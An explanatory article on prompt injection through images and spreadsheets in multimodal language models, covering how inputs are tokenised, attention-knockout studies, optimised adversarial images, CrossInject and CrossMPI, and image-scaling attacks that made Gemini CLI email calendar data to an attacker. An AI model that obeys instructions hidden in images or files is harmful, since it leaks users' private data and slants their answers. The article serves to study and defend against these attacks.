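# Security risks from cross-modal information flow in multimodal language models

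## What does a model receive when it is given an image, a spreadsheet and a text prompt?

A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. A multimodal language model also accepts images or other media. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all do this now, and people give them photographs, scanned invoices, slides and workbooks, often several at a time. Anthropic, which makes Claude, offers add-ins for Microsoft Office in which one conversation can span the open workbook, presentation, document and inbox.

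A carrier is any input that brings content to the model, such as an image, a spreadsheet cell or a text file. Cross-modal information flow occurs when content from one kind of input affects how the model interprets another kind, or what it outputs. Users want most of this flow, since the model needs it to answer a question about a chart. The security problem is that content written by a stranger can affect the model in the same way.

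For example, an analyst might have a workbook with two sheets. The "Model" sheet holds her firm's confidential financial forecast, and the "Benchmarks" sheet holds industry growth figures that she imported from outside. She opens an assistant beside the workbook, adds a screenshot of a table and types, "Compare our growth with the table in the picture." She wrote the prompt and her firm made the "Model" sheet, but the benchmarks and the screenshot may come from people she doesn't know.

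### The picture

Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, describe the usual design. An image encoder, which is a separate neural network, splits the picture into patches of a fixed size and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. The words of the prompt go through a lookup table that holds one vector for every token. Both kinds of vector have the same length, so the system can lay them end to end:

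[v₁, v₂, …, vₘ, t₁, t₂, …, tₙ]

Here the v's stand for the *m* image patches and the t's for the *n* text tokens. From this point on, the model works on a single sequence of *m* + *n* positions. A word printed in the analyst's screenshot reaches the model as part of some patch vectors, without being transcribed into text, and the model can still read it.

Zhang and colleagues worked with LLaVA, a family of open models, but other designs exist. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) lists ways of combining the inputs, from plain concatenation to purpose-built attention layers. Companies disclose less about their closed models, but their developer guides are consistent with these designs. Anthropic's *Vision* defines a visual token as a block of 28 × 28 pixels, so an image takes up ⌈width/28⌉ × ⌈height/28⌉ tokens. A full-screen capture of 1920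 × 1080 pixels is 69 × 39 = 2,691 tokens on Anthropic's newer models, about as many as several pages of prose. OpenAI uses patches of 32 × 32 pixels, so a 1,024 × 1,024 image becomes 1,024 patches on GPT-6 Astra. In Google's *Vision understanding*, the developer sets a budget of 70 to 1,120 visual tokens for each image, and the system cuts the image into up to nine patches for each token in the budget.

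The service may shrink the picture before any of this happens. Resizing is a conversion step, meaning any processing between the original file and the model. For Anthropic's older models, the service first shrinks the same screen capture to 1456 × 819 pixels, or 1,560 tokens, and Anthropic warns that resizing can make text less legible. The picture the model processes can therefore differ from the one the analyst saw, and attackers have learned to exploit this difference.

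Anthropic and OpenAI both state that their models receive no metadata from an image, and OpenAI adds that its models do not receive the original file name either. If the analyst named her screenshot after the website she took it from, the model does not see that name. Anthropic advises people who send several images to type a short label such as "Image 1:" before each. Unless the image itself shows where it came from, the model can learn its source only from text typed alongside it.

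### The workbook

A worksheet has rows and columns, formulas behind its values, merged cells, colours and comments. Software has to flatten the worksheet into a sequence of tokens, which has only an order, and developers have found several ways to do this.

The simplest way to give a model a spreadsheet is serialisation, which means writing the cells out as text. *FinSheet-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models answer questions about financial spreadsheets, converts each workbook into one text file, with commas between the cells and the sheet's name as a heading above each sheet. The paper uses this format on the view that most people who extract spreadsheet data with models do the same. It also calls the format lossy, because only the top-left cell in a merged region keeps its value and the rest come out empty. The analyst's two sheets would end up one below the other in the same file,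 with only a heading, which is also text, between her firm's secrets and a stranger's figures.

Many assistants load only part of the sheet. Cheng (2026), in *A Compact Formula-Aware Spreadsheet Abstraction for Large Language Models*, sets out how his company's tool did this at first, and he considers the procedure very common:

1. The tool sends the model the user's question and asks which ranges of the worksheet it needs in order to answer.
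2. The model replies with a range, for instance A1:E910.
3. The tool fetches the values of that range from the worksheet.
4. It sends them in a second prompt as JSON, a text notation for structured data, together with the earlier exchange.
5. The model answers, and the tool displays the answer.

The procedure affects security because the model's own reply in step 2 determines which private cells enter the sequence. Cheng criticizes the procedure's accuracy and token use. Models are bad at counting commas and brackets, so they can misreport the value at a given row and column even in a small table. Large tables use many tokens or exceed the model's limit, and the formulas tend to be lost.

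Cheng's remedy is to send a compact summary before any detailed content. For each long uniform column, the summary gives the position, the data type, the shared formula if there is one, and a few values from the edges. Cheng tested this on 50 queries with GPT-4.1. Twelve needed nothing from the spreadsheet. Of the other 38, the summary alone was enough for 11, and in the remaining 27 the model requested 77% fewer cells and the whole exchange used 86% fewer tokens. This was a small test of Cheng's own product on an older model, and the savings could well be different elsewhere. The algorithm compresses regular data but passes on irregular cells individually and in full, a side effect that Cheng does not discuss. A remark typed next to 900 benchmark figures would therefore reach the model word for word, even though the figures themselves would be reduced to a handful.

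It is hard to establish how far commercial products work like this. Cheng writes that their techniques for representing or transmitting spreadsheet data are "usually not publicly documented". OpenAI is a partial exception, and according to its *File inputs*, its programming interface reads up to the first 1,000 rows of each sheet and adds a model-generated summary and header information. The answering model therefore receives some information about the workbook in a model's wording, which the analyst never sees.

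An assistant that can run programs has less need for a ready-made text version. In *MBABench* (2026), a test built on finance tasks, coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code write and run code directly on the workbook file. The sequence then contains whatever the code prints. Such agents may still start with some serialised content. In *SheetAlign* (2026), a method for spreadsheet agents, the model receives the instruction, the target locations and a short preview of the workbook before it writes any code. Cells outside this initial content enter the sequence only if a program prints them, and they may well include cells from a sheet that the user has not opened for months.

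The software can also render the worksheet as an image and send that to the model. In *Towards Robust Real-World Spreadsheet Understanding with Multi-Agent Multi-Format Reasoning*, Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026) criticise most methods for treating tables as plain text, which discards font colours, shading and borders that often carry meaning. Their system goes through a spreadsheet region by region. For each region, the main model can run code, request a text version in the typesetting language LaTeX, or have a second model describe a rendered image. A sentence in one cell of "Benchmarks" could therefore reach the main model as code output or as the second model's description of an image. A filter that checks only cell text would cover some of these routes and miss others.

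### One sequence without a boundary

When the model starts its answer, the developer's standing instructions, the analyst's question, the spreadsheet cells and the image patches are all in one sequence. Developers do keep some structure in that sequence. In Anthropic's interface, for example, an image and the question about it are separate blocks of one user message. Attached files may be less clearly marked. In the OpenAI forum thread *Responses API now has expanded file input types*, a developer reported that in private tests attachments seemed to be "simply appended to the user text", with no filename. This is one person's unconfirmed observation, but if it is true, the model would have no sign that it was reading a file.

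Even where such markers exist, the architecture does not enforce them. Attention is the only part of these networks through which one position in the sequence can draw on another. For each pair of positions, the network computes a score and adds a mask term M(s, t), which is −∞ when position *t* comes after position *s* and 0 otherwise. A score of −∞ cuts the connection, so the mask only prevents a position from drawing on later ones. It does not depend on who wrote a token, which file it came from or whether anyone trusts it. The path from an imported cell to the answer is the same kind as the path from the analyst's question, though how much information travels along it, and in which layers, has to be measured experimentally.

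Older computer systems had a similar weakness, and engineers removed it. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, describes telephone networks that carried voices and control signals on the same channel, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. In the 1980s, a new standard moved the commands to a separate channel, and the whistling stopped working. Databases had a comparable problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field. Programmers can now prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never interprets the field's contents as a command.

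No such repair is available for language models. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a database processes data and instructions differently, whereas a model only predicts the next token. Developers can train a model to prioritise instructions over anything in the data that looks like an instruction, and they can mark the data as data. He regards these measures as an overlay on a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between" instructions and data, and he doubts that anyone will ever eliminate the problem as programmers can eliminate SQL injection. His argument is about whether protection can be guaranteed, and only tests can show how often a well-trained model will obey the wrong text.

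### Who the attacker is

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when the attacks consisted of text. Attacks using images followed within about a year. *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (Bagdasaryan et al., July 2023) describes images and sound recordings altered so that two open models, LLaVA and PandaGPT, followed instructions hidden in them. The models still answered questions about the picture correctly, so a user had little reason to suspect that it had been altered.

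The idea that an image can carry instructions to a model became widely understood through simple attacks on GPT-4, soon after OpenAI added image input. *Multi-modal prompt injection image attacks against GPT-4V* (Willison, 2023) collected examples on 14 October 2023. Riley Goodside had uploaded what looked like an empty white square and asked what it said. The model replied that it did not know, then mentioned a sale at a cosmetics chain, because Goodside had written an instruction to do so in off-white letters on the white background. In a more serious example, text in Johann Rehberger's picture led the model to put a summary of the user's conversation into a web address on a server he controlled. The chat window loaded that address as if it were an image, and the summary appeared in his server's logs. Roman Samoilenko had demonstrated the same leak through image links in April 2023 without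 any uploaded picture, and *Markdown images can steal your chat data* (Willison, 2023) notes that OpenAI began to mitigate it that December.

Goodside and Rehberger tested their pictures on their own accounts, but they demonstrated indirect prompt injection, in which a third party places instructions in content that the model reads while working for a user. The attacker needs no access to the system, and the user is the victim. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV, hoping the recruiter's software will follow it.

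In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and gives the model an input that gets it to produce content it is meant to refuse. The same doctored picture could serve as a jailbreak or a prompt injection, depending on who made it and who uploads it. Not all writers separate the two this way. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, allow that a jailbreak can be one form or one goal of prompt injection, though they too list the prompting user and the person who controls external content as separate attackers.

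Exfiltration means sending private data to someone who is not entitled to it. It is one possible result of an attack. The attacker is whoever arranged for the data to leave, usually the person who planted the instruction, as in Rehberger's demonstration.

Researchers report their results as an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal in a test. Two rates are comparable only if the goals match. Suppose that a model writes out the web address with the private summary in it, but the chat window does not load it. The attempt succeeded if the goal was to make the model obey, but failed if the goal was to obtain the data. Of the 65 studies whose empirical details Jain and colleagues tabulate, 58 involve images or video, so there is much less evidence on other carriers.

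The threat to the analyst could come from whoever compiled the benchmarks or whoever made the table in the picture. A jailbreak is not her concern, because she wants an honest comparison rather than forbidden content. Anthropic tells users of its Excel add-in to open only trusted spreadsheets with it, and lists vendor files and data imports among the sources to avoid. *CellShock*, by the security firm PromptArmor, uses a workbook similar to hers, in which growth benchmarks copied from an outside source led the add-in to leak a confidential financial model.

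## How does information from an image change what the model makes of the text?

The attention mask lets every word of a question use information from any image that comes before it. To find out how much the words take from the image, and in which layers, researchers block the words' attention to the image and see how the answer changes. This method, called attention knockout, comes from 2023 work by Geva and colleagues on how text-only models recall facts. Zhang and colleagues extended it to models that process images.

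### Cutting a connection

A language model is a stack of layers. The LLaVA models that Zhang and colleagues studied have 32 or 40. Each layer holds one vector for every position in the sequence. To update a vector, the network computes an attention score for each available position and converts the scores into weights with the softmax function. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the weights add up to 1. The network then uses these weights to average the information from those positions and adds the result to the vector.

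Suppose the sequence has only three positions: an image patch showing a red door, the word "door" and the word "colour". The network is updating "colour". To keep the arithmetic short, let each position hold a single number, its evidence for the answer "red". All the numbers are invented.

| | Image patch | "door" | "colour" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for "red" | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Score | 2 | 1 | 0 |
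| Weight | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Score after knockout | −∞ | 1 | 0 |
| Weight after knockout | 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

In the normal run, "colour" receives 0.67 × 1.0 + 0.24 × 0.1 = 0.69. After the knockout it receives 0.73 × 0.1 = 0.07, so it loses nearly all the evidence for "red". The score must be −∞ because no other score makes the weight exactly 0. Even a score of 0 leaves some weight, as in the normal run, where "colour" has a score of 0 for itself and gets 9% of the weight.

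In a real model, the researcher adds a second condition to the mask term M(s, t):

M(s, t) = −∞ if *t* comes after *s*, or if *s* is in Q and *t* is in I; otherwise 0

Here Q is the set of question positions and I is the set of image positions. Zhang and colleagues used the mask as follows:

1. They gave the model an image and a question that it answered correctly, and recorded the probability p₁ of its answer.
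2. They blocked the chosen connections in a window of nine neighbouring layers.
3. They ran the same input again and recorded the new probability p₂ of the same answer.
4. They computed the relative change, 100 × (p₂ − p₁)/p₁.
5. They moved the window along and repeated this for every layer.

If the probability falls from 0.80 to 0.32, for instance, the change is −60%.

In the example, "door" could have picked up the redness in an earlier layer and passed it on, so cutting off "colour" alone would not block every route. The main experiments therefore cut off all the question positions at once. A model might also do worse simply because its training included no such gaps. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the probability of the answer hardly changed when the team stopped the last position from drawing on itself.

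### From the picture to the question to the answer

The questions came from GQA, a collection of questions about photographs, and were of six types. Three offered a choice, such as whether a door is to the right or the left of a bed. The other three asked what two objects have in common, whether either of two things is present, or what attribute an object has. Each type had about 920 questions, and the team analysed only those that a model had answered correctly.

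In LLaVA-1.5-13b, the largest of the four models, cutting the question off from the image had its greatest effect in the first few layers, where it lowered the probability of the right answer by about 60% on average. A second, smaller drop appeared around the tenth layer. It averaged about 21% for four of the question types and was smaller for the two that involve comparison or logic.

GQA records where each object is in the photograph, so the team could block the patches that show the relevant objects separately from the rest. Blocking the other patches caused most of the first fall, and blocking the patches with the relevant objects caused most of the second. The model seems to add general information about the scene to the question first, and details of the relevant objects a few layers later.

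In the middle layers, information then moves from the question to the last position, where the model predicts the first word of its answer. Cutting this link lowered that word's probability by up to about 30%, but cutting the link from the image to the last position made almost no difference for most question types. When Zhang and colleagues decoded the last position at every layer, the probability of the right word rose from near zero to between 20% and 70% in the middle layers. The word was lowercase at first, and its capitalized form appeared only in the higher layers.

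In these models, information from the image reaches the answer mainly through the vectors at the question's text positions. The analyst's words "Compare our growth with the table in the picture" stay the same on the screen, but a few layers into the network the vectors at those positions also hold information from the screenshot, and the answer depends on these mixed vectors. A check would correctly confirm that her prompt arrived unaltered, but it would not detect this change.

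In the experiments, the image always came before the question. If the question had come first, the attention mask would have prevented the question's tokens from using information from the image, and any mixing of image and text information would have happened at later positions in the sequence.

The same route appears in a much larger model. In *What's in the Image?*, Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) asked the open model InternVL2-76B to describe 80 photographs. A second language model listed the objects in each description, and the researchers compared the lists from before and after a knockout using the F1 score, which is 1 if two lists agree completely and 0 if they have nothing in common. Even mild knockouts gave only about 0.8, mostly because the second model did not identify objects consistently. When the researchers cut the generated words off from the image, the score was still 0.4.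 The generated words could then draw only on the positions of a generic request to describe the image, and those positions held enough visual information to name the main objects. When the researchers instead cut off the request and left the generated words connected to the image, the score was 0.

The two studies differ on which layers matter most. Kaduri and colleagues found that the early layers contribute little and that access to the image in the middle quarter of the layers is nearly enough, whereas the largest fall in LLaVA-1.5-13b came at the first layers. The studies used different models, tasks and ways of blocking layers, so it is hard to say which difference explains the conflicting results. Both support the same path through the text positions, but a defender could not apply a layer number from one model to another.

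A preprint from 2026 looks at the same process through information theory. Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, split up the information about the answer that a layer holds:

I(V, L; Y) = R + U_V + U_L + S

The information about the answer in the average vector of the image positions and the average vector of the text positions can be divided into four parts. The redundant part is available from either vector, two unique parts are each available from only one of them, and the synergy requires both together. In two LLaVA models with 7 billion parameters, the part unique to the image positions peaked in the early layers and then shrank. By the final layer, the part unique to the text positions made up about 82% of the total, the part unique to the image positions about 6%, and the synergy less than 2%.

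U_L covers whatever the text positions hold, wherever it came from, so the 82% does not establish that the models answer questions about pictures mostly from language. The colour of the door counts as visual while it is at the image patch and as linguistic once it has moved to the question. Wu and colleagues call this modal transduction and tested it with a knockout. If visual information normally leaves the image positions through the question, blocking that path should keep it there and raise U_V. U_V rose, as did the synergy and the total amount of information, most of all in tasks that depend heavily on vision.

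The direction of these changes is more certain than the percentages. Wu and colleagues describe their estimate as a proxy, not an exact decomposition, and averaging over all positions may hide joint information held at individual positions. If their account is right, however, the position of a piece of information late in the network is weak evidence of its origin. This would also make knockout harder to use as an audit tool.

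All this evidence comes from open models, because editing the mask requires access to a model's internals. Apart from InternVL2-76B, the models are small, and most of the questions call for a word or phrase about an ordinary photograph. Current closed models are far more capable, take much longer inputs and write much longer answers. They may well mix text and images in a similar way, but these experiments cannot show that they do.

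### Optimising a picture

An attacker can make use of the mixing without knowing which layers do it. Training adjusts a model's parameters to make the right output more probable. The same calculation can leave the parameters alone and adjust the pixels. In general form, the attacker looks for a change δ to the picture that solves

minimise −log P(y* | x + δ, q), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value *i*

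where *x* is the original picture, *q* is the user's question, y* is the output that the attacker wants and ε is the largest change allowed. Making −log P smaller makes the target output more probable, and the limit ε keeps the picture looking much as it did. A computer can calculate how the probability would respond to a slight change in each pixel, change them all accordingly and repeat.

This calculation requires access to a model's inner workings. Having that access to the victim's own model is called white-box access. An attacker without it can optimise the image on an open model and hope that it also works on the victim's, which is called transfer. Transfer matters for closed products because their developers do not publish the models' parameters.

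A photograph altered to steer a model looks to a person like the original with some faint noise and no readable text. The patch vectors the model receives from it need not match any word, because an image can produce a huge range of vectors outside the lookup table that typed text is limited to. Researchers call such a vector a soft prompt when it steers the model like an instruction.

### Pictures that slant the answer

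Early attacks with optimised images tended to force a fixed output, which a user would notice if it had nothing to do with the question. *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder attack, in which the model is meant to answer the user's question sensibly, based on what the picture shows, but with a slant chosen by the attacker. In one example, a user asks about a chart of a falling share price. One altered version of the chart led LLaVA to present the fall as a chance to buy, and another led it to promote a cryptocurrency.

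The attacker in this work controls only the image and does not know what the user will ask. The team therefore optimised each image over a range of likely questions and tested it on others. They used 15 images, 12 goals and three open models. The table shows some of the results as the percentage of answers that met the goal, first for the original image and then for the altered one.

| Goal | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA | InstructBLIP |
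|---|---|---|---|
| Positive tone | 18 → 44 | 13 → 41 | 11 → 43 |
| Negative tone | 16 → 33 | 3 → 5 | 26 → 18 |
| Answer in Spanish | 0 → 80 | 0 → 21 | 0 → 37 |
| Advertising | 0 → 51 | 0 → 33 | 0 → 49 |
| Attacker's web address | 0 → 22 | 0 → 25 | 0 → 31 |

Some answers are positive even when the picture is untouched, so those answers serve as the baseline. Against that baseline, the attack had a clear effect on most goals, though it failed to give LLaVA or InstructBLIP a negative tone. Another language model judged about 96% of the answers relevant to both the question and the picture, so the slant did not usually make an answer irrelevant. This is troubling for someone like the analyst, who would notice a plainly wrong comparison but might miss one that was slightly too favourable to a competitor.

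The altered images sometimes worked better than typed instructions. InstructBLIP included the web address 31% of the time when given the image, but only 1% of the time when told to in text. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that training these models to describe pictures also suppressed some of their ability to follow instructions, and that the images restore it. If so, the advantage over typed text may be specific to models that follow instructions poorly, and would probably shrink in newer ones.

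The attack transferred between open models. Pictures optimised on one version of MiniGPT-4 raised LLaVA's share of positive answers from 13% to 47%. Against GPT-4o, OpenAI's closed model, the share of positive answers fell from 28% to 23% and the share of negative ones went from 5% to 6%. Only the neutral share rose much, from 67% to 83%. The researchers tried ten versions of each picture and reported the best, so these figures may overstate how well the attack works. They mention unknown preprocessing and a different image encoder as possible reasons for the poor result.

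Saving the altered pictures as JPEG files, which discards fine detail, also weakened the attack. MiniGPT-4's share of positive answers fell from 44% to 23%, not far above the 18% for untouched pictures. A different version of the attack, which used a visible patch instead of a disguised change, still reached 52% after the same compression.

### An attacker who also writes the prompt

Wang, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulating Multimodal Agents via Cross-Modal Prompt Injection*, let the attacker do much more. In their CrossInject attack, the attacker alters the picture, adds an optimised string to the typed command and plants an instruction in a document or web page that the agent reads. An agent here is a model that uses outside data or tools to carry out tasks. The attacker knows roughly what the agent is for but has no access to its model, and prepares the material on other, open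 models.

The team built two agents, one for recipes and one for poems, and ran each on two small open models, Qwen2-VL and Phi-3.5-vision. The attack was meant to divert them to unrelated work such as editing a text or judging its sentiment. It succeeded in 8.3% to 97% of attempts, depending on the agent, the model, the task and whether the instruction was in a document or on a web page. Planting the instruction without any optimisation worked in 5.3% to 76.3% of attempts.

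In one set of tests by Wang and colleagues, adding the altered image raised the attack's success rate by 6 to 28 percentage points, while random noise of the same strength added nothing. An earlier attack that relied on the image alone had a 0% success rate in every setting. The image seems to have strengthened an instruction that the model also received as text, and there is no sign that an image alone could have diverted these agents.

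The team also tested the method on a small vehicle driven by Qwen2-VL, using an altered stop sign. A typed command to drive on made the vehicle ignore the sign in 4 of 10 runs, and the full attack made it do so in 9 of 10. Ten runs is a small sample, but the direction of the effect matches the other tests.

CrossInject is a poor match for the analyst's situation because it adds a string to the user's question. She types her own question, and a stranger who supplies a screenshot or benchmark figures can't add anything to it. The tests without that string are closer to her case, and the attack still succeeded in 50% to 81% of attempts. But the picture and the document both carried hostile content in those tests, so the same attacker would have to supply two of her sources.

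### CrossMPI and its 66%

The strongest claim about cross-modal flow comes from Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation*. Their attack, CrossMPI, alters only the image and is supposed to change how the model interprets the text. In one test, the user asks whether there is any cutlery in a photograph. The attacker wants the model to behave as if it had been shown a sheep and asked which animal is in the picture.

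Yang and colleagues add a term to the objective so that the altered picture should not only raise the probability of the target answer but also produce vectors inside the network that resemble those for the attacker's question and picture. They apply this term in the middle layers, where their measurements indicate that text and image combine. The attacker has no access to the victim's model but must know the exact question and the original image. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the attack's dependence on specific prompts is a limitation, which is severe in practice.

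The paper reports an average success rate of 66.36%, which is the mean of 18 results for six open target models on three collections of images. Each result uses the source model that produced the most successful optimised pictures, and an attacker might not know in advance which one that is. The appendix gives the results for all the source models. Across the 63 combinations in which source and target differ, the success rate averages about 41%. The rate varies widely by source model. Pictures optimised on one version of MiniGPT-4 averaged 69% on the other models, while those optimised on Qwen2-VL averaged 14%.

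Success rates vary just as much between target models. Five of the six targets are older designs, and on four of those CrossMPI's success rate often exceeded 80%. On Qwen2.5-VL, the newest target, it reached 12.75%, 29.41% and 20.59% on the three collections, even with the closely related Qwen2-VL as the source. These figures do not support Yang and colleagues' conclusion that an attacker with a model of the same type as the victim's can expect high success rates.

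The paper's figures are also inconsistent. It reports an average lead of 49 percentage points over four rival attacks, one of which is the image part of CrossInject. That rival averages 40.73% in the main table but 54.57% in the running text and the appendix, so CrossMPI's lead over it is either about 26 points or about 12. The sample size is unclear. The paper describes using 500 images from each collection, yet one reported result, 12.75%, would be 63.75 images out of 500. Many of the percentages would fit a sample of about 100, for example 13 out of 102. The effect on the older models is far too large for these problems to mean that the attack fails, but they do make 66% a bad estimate of its effect on a model chosen at random.

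| Attack | What the attacker controls | What the attacker must know | Success on open models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interpreting images (Zhang and colleagues) | The image | Not the question | 41–44% for a positive tone, 22–31% for a web address | GPT-4o: no rise in positive answers, one point in negative ones |
| CrossInject (Wang and colleagues) | The image, the typed command and outside data | Roughly what the agent does | 8.3–97% | None in the main tests |
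| CrossMPI (Yang and colleagues) | The image | The exact question and the original image | 66% with the best source, about 41% over all sources | None |

The success rates in the table measure different things, so they are not a ranking of the attacks. Making a model name a sheep is easier than making it edit a text, and a positive tone can occur by chance. As the last column shows, only one of the three papers reports a test on a closed model, GPT-4o, and the attack had almost none of its intended effect there. GPT-4o is now an old model, and other methods may transfer better, but these papers provide no evidence that an optimised picture would work on a current commercial assistant.

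### Do the layer studies explain the attacks?

Information from the image enters the question's token positions, and the model's answer depends on what those positions hold. In principle, an attacker who can alter the image therefore has some influence on the model's internal representation of the question, even without changing its text.

They reveal much less about why a particular picture works. The self-interpreting images were optimised for the output alone, without targeting any layer. CrossMPI targets the layers where text and image combine, and Yang and colleagues tested whether this helps. Targeting the middle layers raised success on the other models by at most about three percentage points compared with targeting the first or last layers. If the sample was around 100 images, that is a difference of three images. The optimisation seems able to produce the desired output by targeting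 almost any layer.

It is also uncertain whether CrossMPI changes how the model interprets the question, as its name implies. When a model asked about cutlery replies that there is a sheep, it may have taken the question for a different one, or it may only have processed the picture as one of a sheep. Yang and colleagues say that the image part of CrossInject changes how the model processes the picture and leaves the question's meaning intact. Yet by their measure CrossInject succeeds 41% or 55% of the time, depending on which of their figures one uses. An attack could therefore score high on that measure while changing only how the model processes the picture.

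Knockout could help settle this. Researchers could take altered images that work as attacks, cut the question off from the image in the layers where the two mix, and see whether the attacks still succeed. Yang and colleagues considered using knockout to choose their layers but preferred another technique, and their paper does not include this experiment. The experiment would need a careful comparison with unaltered images, because the same cut also turns many correct answers into wrong ones.

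## Where does the model's input differ from what people and filters check?

An optimised picture steers the model with noise that nobody can read. An attacker can also write the instruction in plain words but have people and filters check a version of the file where those words don't appear. Any conversion step can create this gap, such as when a service shrinks an image, a program extracts a document's text, or a font determines which letters appear on the screen. If the analyst approves her original file but the model receives a converted one, nobody has checked the model's input.

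### What shrinking does to a picture

Software that shrinks an image to a quarter of its width and height has to turn each block of 4 × 4 pixels into a single pixel. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour reduction, keeps one pixel from each block and ignores the other 15. In a 1,024 × 1,024 image, only 65,536 of the 1,048,576 pixels affect the result.

Suppose a 16-pixel block is light grey, with a brightness of 200 on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and an attacker blackens the one pixel that downscaling keeps. The block's average brightness falls only to (15 × 200 + 0)/16 = 187.5, so a person would notice a faint speckle at most. In the smaller picture, the block becomes a single, completely black pixel. By doing the same in selected blocks, the attacker can draw letters that appear only in the smaller picture.

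This is a case of aliasing, in which samples taken too far apart show a pattern that differs from the original. Xiao and colleagues turned it into an attack on image classifiers in 2019. Bentham's Gaze's *Exploring an Attack on Image Scaling Algorithms* (2021) describes their example, a picture of sheep that shows a wolf when reduced. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, explained why so many resizing programs are vulnerable. Most programs calculate each new pixel as a weighted average of the old pixels in a small window. If the window is σ pixels wide and the picture shrinks by a factor of β in each direction, the share *r* of old pixels that count has an upper limit:

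r ≤ (σ/β)²

| Method | Window width σ | Limit for β = 4 | Limit for β = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 6% | 2% |
| Bilinear | 2 | 25% | 6% |
| Bicubic | 4 | 100% | 25% |
| Area averaging | β | 100% | 100% |

The attacker usually can't change the window but can raise β by supplying a larger picture. In the 2020 versions of OpenCV and TensorFlow, two common libraries, the first three methods had the fixed widths in the table. A third library, Pillow, widened its windows in proportion to β for every method except nearest neighbour. Area averaging gives all the pixels in a block the same weight, so the reduced pixel in the example would have a brightness of 187.5.

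Quiring and colleagues showed manipulated photographs to 36 people. The participants missed most of the manipulations with OpenCV and TensorFlow once β exceeded 5, but always spotted the hidden picture with Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods. The team recommended area averaging, or a filter that first rebuilds the decisive pixels from their neighbours. Co-author Konrad Rieck said in a TU Braunschweig press release (2020) that nobody had yet reported a real attack.

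### The Trail of Bits demonstrations

The early attacks made a classifier give the wrong label, but when the target is a language model, the shrunken image can contain written instructions for it to follow. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, published in August 2025 by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes such attacks on commercial products. In the most serious one, the user gives a harmless-looking image to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. When the system shrinks the image, an instruction appears, and the assistant sends data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address. Trail of Bits had connected the assistant to Zapier, a service that operates other apps, with default settings that approve every action without asking the user.

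Trail of Bits also succeeded against Gemini's web and programming interfaces, Google Assistant on an Android phone, the agent service Genspark, and Vertex AI Studio, Google's console for developers. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size image while the model processed the reduced one, so even a careful user would have inspected the wrong image. Resizing programs differ, so the firm first had to identify each product's method with test images, and an image made for one product may fail on another. The firm showed that these products were vulnerable but did not report how often the attacks worked.

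Trail of Bits names Google Gemini, Vertex AI and Genspark in its list of disclosures. Neither the list nor the firm's article records a reply from the companies, so it is unclear what they have changed.

Trail of Bits recommends that developers limit the dimensions of uploaded images instead of shrinking them. If a product does convert an image, it should show the user a preview of the result, even in command-line tools and programming interfaces. The strongest measure, according to the firm, is to require the user's explicit confirmation before text in an image can start a sensitive action. In the calendar attack, a confirmation request would have given the user a chance to stop the email without finding the hidden text.

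Limiting an image's dimensions helps because it keeps the scaling ratio β small. When Anthropic's service shrinks a full-screen capture for its older models, β is about 1.3. When Quiring and colleagues tested a reduction of that size with a one-pixel window, the hidden picture was visible in the original. An ordinary screenshot therefore hides this attack poorly, but a stranger could send the analyst a much larger one.

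Trail of Bits advises against relying on a safer resizing method, the first defence Quiring and colleagues proposed. Later research partly supports both positions. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (2022) found most scaling defences ineffective when the attacker also targets the model behind the resizer. But in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023), Quiring, Müller and Rieck reliably detected attacks that replace the whole reduced image, even when the attacker adapted to their detection methods.

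A newer kind of attack image works even against area averaging. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) generated scenes with busy textures, such as foliage or woven cloth, and worked words into the pattern. The words are probably formed by broad areas of light and dark, which survive averaging, while the fine texture hides them at full size. They showed 300 of these images to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini 3 Flash, at 512 × 512 pixels and again after reduction. They counted an attempt as successful if the model reported the words in the reduced version but not at full size.

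The average success rate was 58.75% at 64 × 64 pixels. It fell to 17.68% at 128 × 128, 6.85% at 224 × 224 and 5.60% at 336 × 336. Zhao and colleagues describe the smallest size as a stress test. It is extreme, since a 64 × 64 image would take up only nine visual tokens by Anthropic's formula. A model that reports the words also does not necessarily obey them. When the team put the images on web pages, agents running on GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash took a relevant harmful action in about 4% of cases, compared with about 2% in the baseline runs. The study also does not establish that a person would miss the words, because its measure of success depends only on the models' answers.

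*Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) reports much higher success rates, but only for one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 20 images. The abstract gives 84.5%, while the results section gives 87% to 91%. The paper also calls its image changes imperceptible without having tested them on people, so it adds little evidence.

### Fonts and comments

A computer stores each letter as a number, and the font supplies the shape to draw for it. The author of a PDF or web page can include an altered font that draws different shapes, so that the file contains one sentence and the page displays another. A person then reads the displayed sentence, while a program that extracts the text passes the stored one to the model.

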